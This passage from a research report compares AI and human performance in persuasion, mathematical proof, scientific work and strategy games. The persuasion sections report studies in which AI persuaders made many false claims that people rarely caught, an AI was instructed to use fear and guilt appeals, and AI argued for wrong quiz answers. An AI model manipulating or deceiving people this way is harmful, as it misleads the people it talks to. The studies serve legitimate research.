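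There is little sign that any individual was more persuasive than the AI. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments. The individual estimates are rough, because a typical debater held fewer than 20 conversations in the first experiment and the statistical method pulls unusual results towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that luck alone would produce if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. AI was therefore superhuman at changing stated attitudes in typed conversations, at least compared with the people in these experiments.

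AI also led on each of the ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

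With coaching, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. The table's 4.6 comes from an analysis that combines three experiments, so comparing it with the 4.1 understates the drop. The coaching also lasted only eight hours, whereas professional Go players had years to study superhuman programs, and their play improved.

### Slowing the AI down

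The second experiment also tested an AI restricted to roughly human speed and length. In the first experiment, debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers therefore delayed this AI's replies by about 92 seconds and told it to aim for an average of 51 words.

Models often miss a word limit, so the researchers corrected the target every day. Suppose a model's messages had averaged 61 words by the time half the conversations were complete. To bring the overall average down to 51, its target for the other half would be

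(51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words.

The slowed AI wrote 55 words per message, close to the coached debaters' 59. The difference between their scores was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. AI without the limits scored 4.2 points higher than the slowed version, so limiting length and speed removed the AI's whole advantage over the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the words matter because they carry more factual claims. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. People and AI did not clearly differ in persuasive effect after adjusting for the number of claims. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the normal one for the strength of its arguments and how much they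 had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable and understanding it was.

The experiment can't show how more claims persuade. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. The claims apparently don't have to be true, since the number of *accurate* claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

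The extra words brought sharply diminishing returns. In a typical conversation, the normal AI wrote about 1,900 words (6.5 turns of 294 words), while a coached debater wrote about 280 (4.7 turns of 59 words). The AI used nearly seven times as many words to gain about four points. It can't keep increasing the number of words either, because the other person has to read them. At 240 words a minute, reading 1,900 words takes about eight minutes, more than half of a 14-minute conversation, and beyond that point the reader's speed limits the exchange more than the writer's does.

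### Is fifty words the limit?

Anyone who expects machines to surpass people can point to AI's results at full speed, since fast writing is one of the general advantages of machines and a political campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down. But when each reply was limited to about 50 words and a minute and a half, leading models only tied with well-prepared people, perhaps because nobody can get much more out of 50 words. That result can be used to argue that people are near the limit. Both views can be right, because the first is about how persuasive any conversation can be, and the second is about how persuasive a conversation of a given length can be.

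But a tie is weak evidence of a limit, since both sides could be equally far below it. The debaters had practised writing short messages for hours and had seen which of their conversations worked. The slowed AI had only an instruction to be brief and a strategy that researchers chose because it worked well for AI writing at full length. Developers could train a model to persuade in 50 words by rewarding the messages that persuade people most, but nobody knows how well it would do.

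The tie is stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the limits on human speed are "irrelevant in most areas". A typed conversation about policy needs neither fast reactions nor long calculations, yet writing speed seems to have determined who was more persuasive. Speed may also matter in other work where doing more improves the result and the other person will wait only a limited time.

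Their claim that people can make up for such limits with simple tools is still open. The software in these experiments blocked copying and pasting, to stop people from using AI, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send 300 words in a few seconds. Using prepared answers might close much of the gap without any AI, but nobody has tested this against these models.

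### Donations

The fourth experiment measured donations. Each person received a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves.

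AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person relative to the control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe AI as more than three times as effective. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference is clear (interval 11.3 to 18.1). People who talked to AI were more likely to donate, and those who did gave more.

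The stakes were much lower than in the canvassers' normal work. Their firm's donors had given an average of about £36.50, whereas the people in the experiment decided what to do with a pound they had just received. The canvassers also had to type, which may not be what made them good at their jobs.

Throughput is a less certain explanation for this result, because the donation experiment didn't include a slowed AI. In the petition experiments, extra information changed attitudes but didn't produce more signatures. People in the donation experiment rated AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods they were asked about, with the largest gap on helping them plan how to act. But people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything, so these ratings don't show which method worked.

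### How long the effects last

Most of the attitude change faded over the following months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI was still 1.5 points ahead (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

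Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the effect remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Effects on belief in conspiracy theories may last longer. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), conversations with GPT-4 about people's own conspiracy theories reduced those beliefs by about 21%, and the effect was still there two months later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study, changes in moral judgments lasted at least two weeks.

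Rapid fading may not matter to a campaign that can reach people the day before an election, but it matters a great deal to one that wants to change a country's opinions, unless repeated conversations sustain the effect. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of conversations in which people discussed the same subject with an AI every week for four weeks, should help researchers study whether they do.

### Speech and face-to-face contact

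If typing speed explains AI's lead, the lead should shrink in speech. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds come to about 34 words a minute. People talk several times faster than that, while an AI can't usefully talk much faster than a listener can follow.

Experiments have shown that AI can persuade people aloud, but not that it is more persuasive than a person. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk to an AI about the merits of feminism. Opinions became more favourable even when the AI wasn't told to take a side. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people exchanged short audio clips with an AI and changed their views more than a control group did. Neither experiment included human persuaders.

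Presenting the AI as an animated character may also make it more persuasive. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) found that people chose more sustainable products after talking to an animated character, in one version a beluga whale, than after a text chat. This experiment didn't compare AI with people either.

People might have more of an advantage face to face, because they can build rapport and use their standing with the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues mention two findings that weaken this expectation. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and skilled, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. Both findings are about people rather than AI, and neither involves meeting in person.

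### Friends, rivals and wary targets

The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were all strangers to the people they talked to. Much real persuasion happens between people who know each other, such as friends or a doctor and a patient, and trust may matter more there than a long list of facts. A chatbot that someone has used daily for a year might earn some of that trust, but a 14-minute conversation can't show whether it would.

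Each person in the experiments also heard only one side. In an election, a voter may hear from an AI for each party, and their effects could largely cancel out. A rival could also point out false claims, which people rarely noticed on their own. A persuader who makes 37 claims gives a rival more to attack than one who makes 12, so making many claims might work less well when someone is arguing back.

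Better evidence about wary targets comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), in which people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. On the first question, Claude's success rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the human persuaders'. The human persuaders' success rate stayed the same as the quiz went on, but Claude's lead fell by about a point per question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth.

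Claude seems to have lost ground because people caught it arguing for wrong answers. After someone stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed Claude on later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, almost exactly the rate for human persuaders. Catching a human persuader in the same way made no significant difference to how often people followed them later.

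Warnings can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some people read a general warning before talking to an AI that tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group read the warning and also learned what that AI was trying to achieve. The protection the title claims may depend on more than knowing that a machine is involved, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

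### Acts against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about acts of this kind, so neither the debaters' defeat nor the donations to charity can refute it. The quiz comes closer, because people earned money for correct answers and lost some if they followed bad advice. Alone, they got 70.2% right. When a human persuader argued for the wrong answer, they got 62.4% right, and when Claude did, 55.1%. Claude therefore lowered their accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders, who also earned money when they succeeded.

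The quiz still doesn't fully test the prediction. The prediction concerns trained people, but the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with a bonus. The quiz takers also didn't knowingly act against their interest, since they thought they were choosing the right answer, and they lost little if they were wrong. Fraud often works through false beliefs too, so the result is relevant, but persuading someone to hand over their savings is much harder than persuading them to choose a wrong quiz answer.

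Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested somewhat more realistic decisions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, Gemini 3 Pro argued for putting more money in one of two invented funds, and people could then stake a small real bonus on the plan they had chosen. They were more likely to stake it after talking to the AI than after reading cards that argued for one of the funds. In the health experiments, people could give up part of a bonus for a trial of an invented food supplement, and the AI had no significant effect on what they did. None of the experiments used human persuaders.

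The researchers also tested whether manipulation makes an AI more persuasive. When they told Gemini to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The version told to manipulate was no better at changing people's views on policy. It did better on some measures of belief in finance and health, so the effect of manipulation seems to depend on the subject.

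Akbulut and colleagues limited the possible losses because causing people real harm would be unethical. The prediction is therefore hard to test directly, but researchers can imitate the slow build-up of trust in a real fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines "romance-baiting", in which swindlers spend weeks or months befriending someone online before steering them into a fake investment. Its seven-day study was designed to compare how much trust and obedience AI agents and human operators could win from people who didn't know about the arrangement. Such studies still can't let anyone lose their savings, so the best evidence on large losses may have to come from investigations of real scams.

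## Science: solving problems, choosing them and testing the answers

Science involves at least four kinds of work: choosing a problem worth solving, solving it, designing and running tests, and judging what the results show. A machine could surpass people at one of these and still be poor at the others. If machines surpass people where feedback is good, then how well they do at each kind of work should depend on how good the feedback is during training.

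| Part of science | What shows that an attempt was good | How long this takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving a stated problem | A proof checker accepts the answer, or a new measurement agrees with it | Seconds to months |
| Choosing a problem | Other researchers find the answer useful | Years or decades |
| Designing and running tests | The test separates the possible explanations, and others can repeat it | Hours in software, years in medicine |
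| Judging a result | Later evidence supports the judgment | Often years, sometimes never |

AI should therefore surpass people first at solving problems it is given, especially in mathematics, where software can check new proofs.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

The clearest case outside mathematics is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well researchers can predict these shapes. Every two years, the organisers hand out chains whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published.

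The main score averages four percentages, the shares of amino acids predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and its second version scored 87 in 2020. The second version's median across all the proteins in the 2020 contest was 92.4, and researchers informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

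AlphaFold had an excellent training signal because laboratories had spent half a century measuring about 170,000 protein shapes and putting them in a public database. It learned from these correct answers and surpassed specialists at predicting protein shapes, but people had stated the problem, collected the answers and agreed on how to score predictions. The score leaves out other things biologists want to know, such as how a protein moves or whether a drug will bind to it.

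### Mathematics with and without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers software can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43 problems.

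The sets differ because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but those errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, not 5%.

Somebody already knew the answer to every Tier 4 problem, so a high score can't show that a model solves problems that people can't. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set is a better test because it contains 68 open problems, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved 2 of the 68, or about 3%, within the fixed budget.

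That is better than it looks next to 97.6%, because these were open problems, which nobody had solved. A fair comparison would give good mathematicians the same 68 problems and a similar budget, and most of the mathematicians would probably solve none.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he personally didn't know of a solution.

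### What a machine-checked proof settles

The strongest AI results since then rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean has a small program called the kernel, which accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel will therefore reject bad arguments even if a model produces thousands of them.

But a message that Lean has accepted a proof is not enough by itself. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask first:

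1. *Does the code state the right problem?* Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes the statement too *easy* is more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass.
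2. *Does the code compile?* Somebody has to run all of it without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* The theorem at the end of the code has to be exactly the one that people checked, and not a similar one.
4. *Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?* Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains the usual remedy, which is to run several kernels written in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

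It can be hard to check that a formal statement says what it is meant to say. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about symmetry. To understand what the code states, a person has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

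If all four answers are satisfactory, the theorem is almost certainly true. It may still be old or unimportant, and the argument in the accompanying paper may differ from the one in the code. Hurrying is also risky. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

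### How far people have checked the AI-written proofs

The first very famous result was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an idealised fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The question is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Forecasters had thought AI very unlikely to solve one in 2026.

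About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need nearly 800 years to read them, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

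The proof uses an outside force to push the fluid, which the official problem allows. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that three days later the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" settled and promised an unhurried review. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written proof don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the written proof.

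On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company's unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems and used, on average, as much computing power per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model's success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because one group can contain several results and OpenAI left out results it didn't consider significant.

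Checking of these manuscripts is far from complete. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it published about half the results without full verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

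Lean code can also cover less than readers assume. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. By mid-November, nobody had systematically checked the collection against all four of Buzzard's questions, although he had no reason to expect failures. The three withdrawals therefore reflect only the serious errors found so far.

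Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium Problem, showing that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. The other half asks whether the theory rules out particles without mass. Five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten believes that the other half has no such groundwork, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

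The Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough check. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model.

A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) satisfactorily answered all four of Buzzard's questions. Experts had already vetted the statement, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several kernels had accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged his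 own run in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, one that involves no outside force. Nobody could fully check it then, because the two had not yet released a data file that a key step depends on.

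### Whose achievement is it?

The Riemann proof is probably the most impressive result, but it came from a human-AI team. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me" (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*). Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see this as a preview of "centaur science", a term that recalls human-computer chess teams. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance, or how long such guidance will stay useful.

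OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a machine can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's report that Alpöge gave repeated guidance over months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. If most of the proofs hold up, AI has solved hundreds of open problems in many fields in a few hours each, which is more than any individual mathematician has done. That would make AI already superhuman at solving stated problems across mathematics as a whole, though a specialist may still do better in a particular field.

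A rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, appeared within hours of Alpöge's announcement. If it is correct, one person solved the problem at about the same time as the team. Torres reports that readers using AI models quickly found problems in the draft, but mathematicians were still working through it several days later, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

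### Choosing a problem

People chose nearly all of these problems. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem. Such a rumour is useful to a machine or a person because it suggests which problems may now be solvable.

Choosing problems well is hard to practise because feedback is slow. A problem's value may also depend on what people learn while solving it. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection. Nobody understands all of Alpöge's proof, so nobody can yet say whether it contains either. Alpöge has admitted that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

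Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and thinks the work of understanding can now begin. Even a proof that nobody can explain probably helps people reach the understanding both mathematicians care about, because they can now study an argument that they know to be correct.

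Direct comparisons of research ideas come from computer science. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 researchers each write a proposal about language models, while an AI system wrote others on the same topics. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI's ideas as more novel, by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale, and perhaps slightly less feasible. Most of the researchers came up with their ideas on the spot, so these may not have been their best.

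In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers rated the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, which closed the gap and left the human ideas slightly ahead on many measures.

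These studies used models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what models can do now. The drop in ratings is more useful as evidence about the training signal. If developers had trained a model on the first set of ratings, they would have rewarded ideas that sound good in a proposal. The second set was a better signal, but each rating took over 100 hours of a researcher's time. A model that can run the experiments itself would greatly reduce that time in computer science, but not in fields that need a laboratory.

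### Running the research and judging the result

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two machine-learning papers, which were unpublished so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

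Engineering gives quick feedback because a program either runs or fails. It takes judgment to tell whether a set of experiments answers the question, and an agent gets no error message when its evidence is weak. That may explain why the agents succeeded at the engineering but failed to answer the questions with their experiments. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The original authors knew the questions unusually well, but they may not have been neutral judges because they had already answered those questions in their own way.

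In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since a model can help with a discovery and still rely on other people's unpublished work. But they give very different impressions of what Claude can do by itself. Knowing what information Claude received, and when, would help settle this. A cleaner test would give a model only public data and compare its conclusions with results that a laboratory hasn't shared with anyone.

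OpenAI faced a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster questioned whether the company had used drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denies using them. Lean can't settle such disputes because it checks whether a theorem is true, not where the ideas came from.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean even for the first of these. Software can't certify that an enzyme does what a model predicts, so somebody has to test it in a laboratory. Claims about discoveries in biology will therefore take longer to check, and a model will get less practice.

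### Do experiments set the pace?

Many people argue that smarter machines won't speed science up much, because cells grow and patients recover no faster when the scientist is more intelligent. Suppose a project takes ten years, four for thinking and six for experiments done one after another. If a machine thinks *k* times as fast and needs only 1/*m* as many experiments, then

time in years = 4/k + 6/m

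| Thinking speed | Experiments needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as people | All | 10 years |
| 1,000 times faster | All | about 6 years |
| 1,000 times faster | Half | about 3 years |
| 1,000 times faster | A tenth | about 7 months |

Speed alone less than doubles the pace here. The usual reply is that a better scientist also chooses better experiments, and the last two rows show how much that could matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts both points in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He grants that experiments and clinical trials take time however intelligent the researcher is, but he expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He has a commercial interest in that forecast.

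Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals has some effect. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If the chemicals can be tested in mixtures, a scientist can check half of the remaining ones each time and needs only ten tests, because ten halvings are enough to pick one chemical out of 1,024 (2¹⁰). But if all the chemicals are equally likely to work, nobody, however intelligent, can reliably find the right one with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests. To do better, a scientist has to know something beforehand that makes some chemicals more likely than others.

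Existing data can sometimes provide that knowledge, as it did for AlphaFold, whose predictions let researchers skip many laboratory measurements. This supports the reply, but AlphaFold needed about 170,000 earlier measurements. In a field without such records, somebody may have to collect them first.

Better choices can also save money without saving much time. Suppose a company tests ten drugs at once in trials that take eight years, and one works. A machine that could pick the right drug beforehand would make nine trials unnecessary, but patients would still wait eight years for the drug. With the same budget, the company could instead test ten promising drugs and perhaps find several that work. The field would then make more discoveries per decade, though each would take as long as before.

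Some waits are also very hard to shorten. It takes at least five years to observe directly whether a treatment improves five-year survival. Researchers can look for an earlier sign, such as tumour shrinkage, but they first need evidence that the sign predicts survival.

Slow experiments hold back human scientists as well as machines, so they are a reason to expect slower progress. They help people stay ahead only where a machine needs the results for practice and can't get enough of them.

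## Strategy: games, businesses and long-run plans

Strategy here means choosing actions toward a distant goal, against or among others who adapt, usually without knowing everything they know. Chess fits only part of this definition, because the opponent adapts but both players see the whole board. The rules of chess also stay the same, and players learn the result within hours and can play again. A company entering a new market may get only one attempt. Rivals can cut their prices or a government can change the law halfway through, and if the company fails after five years, its directors may never agree on whether the plan was bad or they were unlucky.

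Strategy in business or war therefore lacks much of what helped machines at chess, above all quick feedback and unlimited practice. Poker and some board games offer both but hide part of the situation from players, so they show whether hidden information alone is enough to keep people ahead of machines.

### Poker

In chess, the best move depends only on the position. In poker, it also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. The opponent has to pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a share *b* of the player's bets are bluffs, which lose when the opponent calls, and the rest always win, then calling earns the opponent on average

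200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100

This is zero when *b* is one third. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent profits by always calling. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can safely fold every time, and the player's good hands earn less. So nobody can judge whether a particular bluff was right without knowing how often the player bluffs.

Programs learned such frequencies through a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision in a practice hand, the program calculates how much better it would have done with each alternative action, its "regret" for not taking that action. It then chooses high-regret actions more often. In a common version, if its regret is 30 chips for not raising and 10 for not calling, it next raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. Over a very large number of hands between two players, its average play approaches an *equilibrium*,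 a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Earlier poker programs had been easier to exploit. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes PsOpti, a 2002 program whose unconventional play confused most people. Gautam Rao beat it by exploiting its failure to adapt to him. Polaris, a 2007 program that used regret minimisation, narrowly lost to two professionals, but it later became the first program to beat a group of professionals by a statistically significant margin. In 2017, Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin at two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have.

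With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing, because two players' choices can together hurt a third who has made no mistake. Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built in 2019, instead searched a few moves ahead for good replies to what its opponents might do, and varied its play so that they couldn't read it. It decisively beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, the most widely played form of poker.

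### Diplomacy and Stratego

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. All the pieces are visible, but each player has to guess what the others intend. Meta's 2022 program Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, planned its own moves, and wrote messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This was strong play, but the opponents were ordinary league entrants, so the result doesn't show that Cicero was better than the best human players.

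Stratego involves far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. The opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. A program can consider all 1,326 pairs of cards that a Texas hold'em player might hold, but not all of the more than 10³³ ways a Stratego player might arrange the pieces. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three of a website's all-time Stratego ranking, but the best people were still ahead.

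Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe the first program to surpass them. Ataraxos doesn't try to consider every possible arrangement:

1. *It practises against itself.* One neural network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them. In games with hidden information, a change in one side's play changes what works for the other, and training can go round in circles. Ataraxos therefore makes large changes early in training and smaller ones later.
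2. *It learns to guess what is hidden.* A further network studies the practice games, in which the true identity of every piece is available, and learns to predict the opponent's pieces from what a player can see.
3. *It searches among likely arrangements.* During a match, Ataraxos generates plausible versions of the hidden pieces, plays out possible moves against each version, and becomes more likely to choose the moves that did well.

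Ataraxos's main opponent was Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 of their 20 games, drew 4 and lost 1, which implies a lead of about 300 Elo points. It also won 38 of 40 games against people at the 2025 world championship. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial projects had spent millions on computing.

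Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. But people had used the Go program KataGo for about three years before another program found the ring trap, so 20 games can't show that Ataraxos has no similar weakness.

Similar methods have worked in other games. Versions of Ataraxos won all four of their 50-game series against three world champions at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information, by 189–67 and 32–18. Because the game runs in real time, faster reactions may explain some of the lead, as they probably did when AlphaStar beat professionals at StarCraft.

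People still won 26% and 36% of the Generals.io games, much more than the best person could expect against a chess program. But even a perfect player sometimes guesses wrong and loses in a game with hidden information, so these wins don't mean that people are closer to the task limit than they are in chess.

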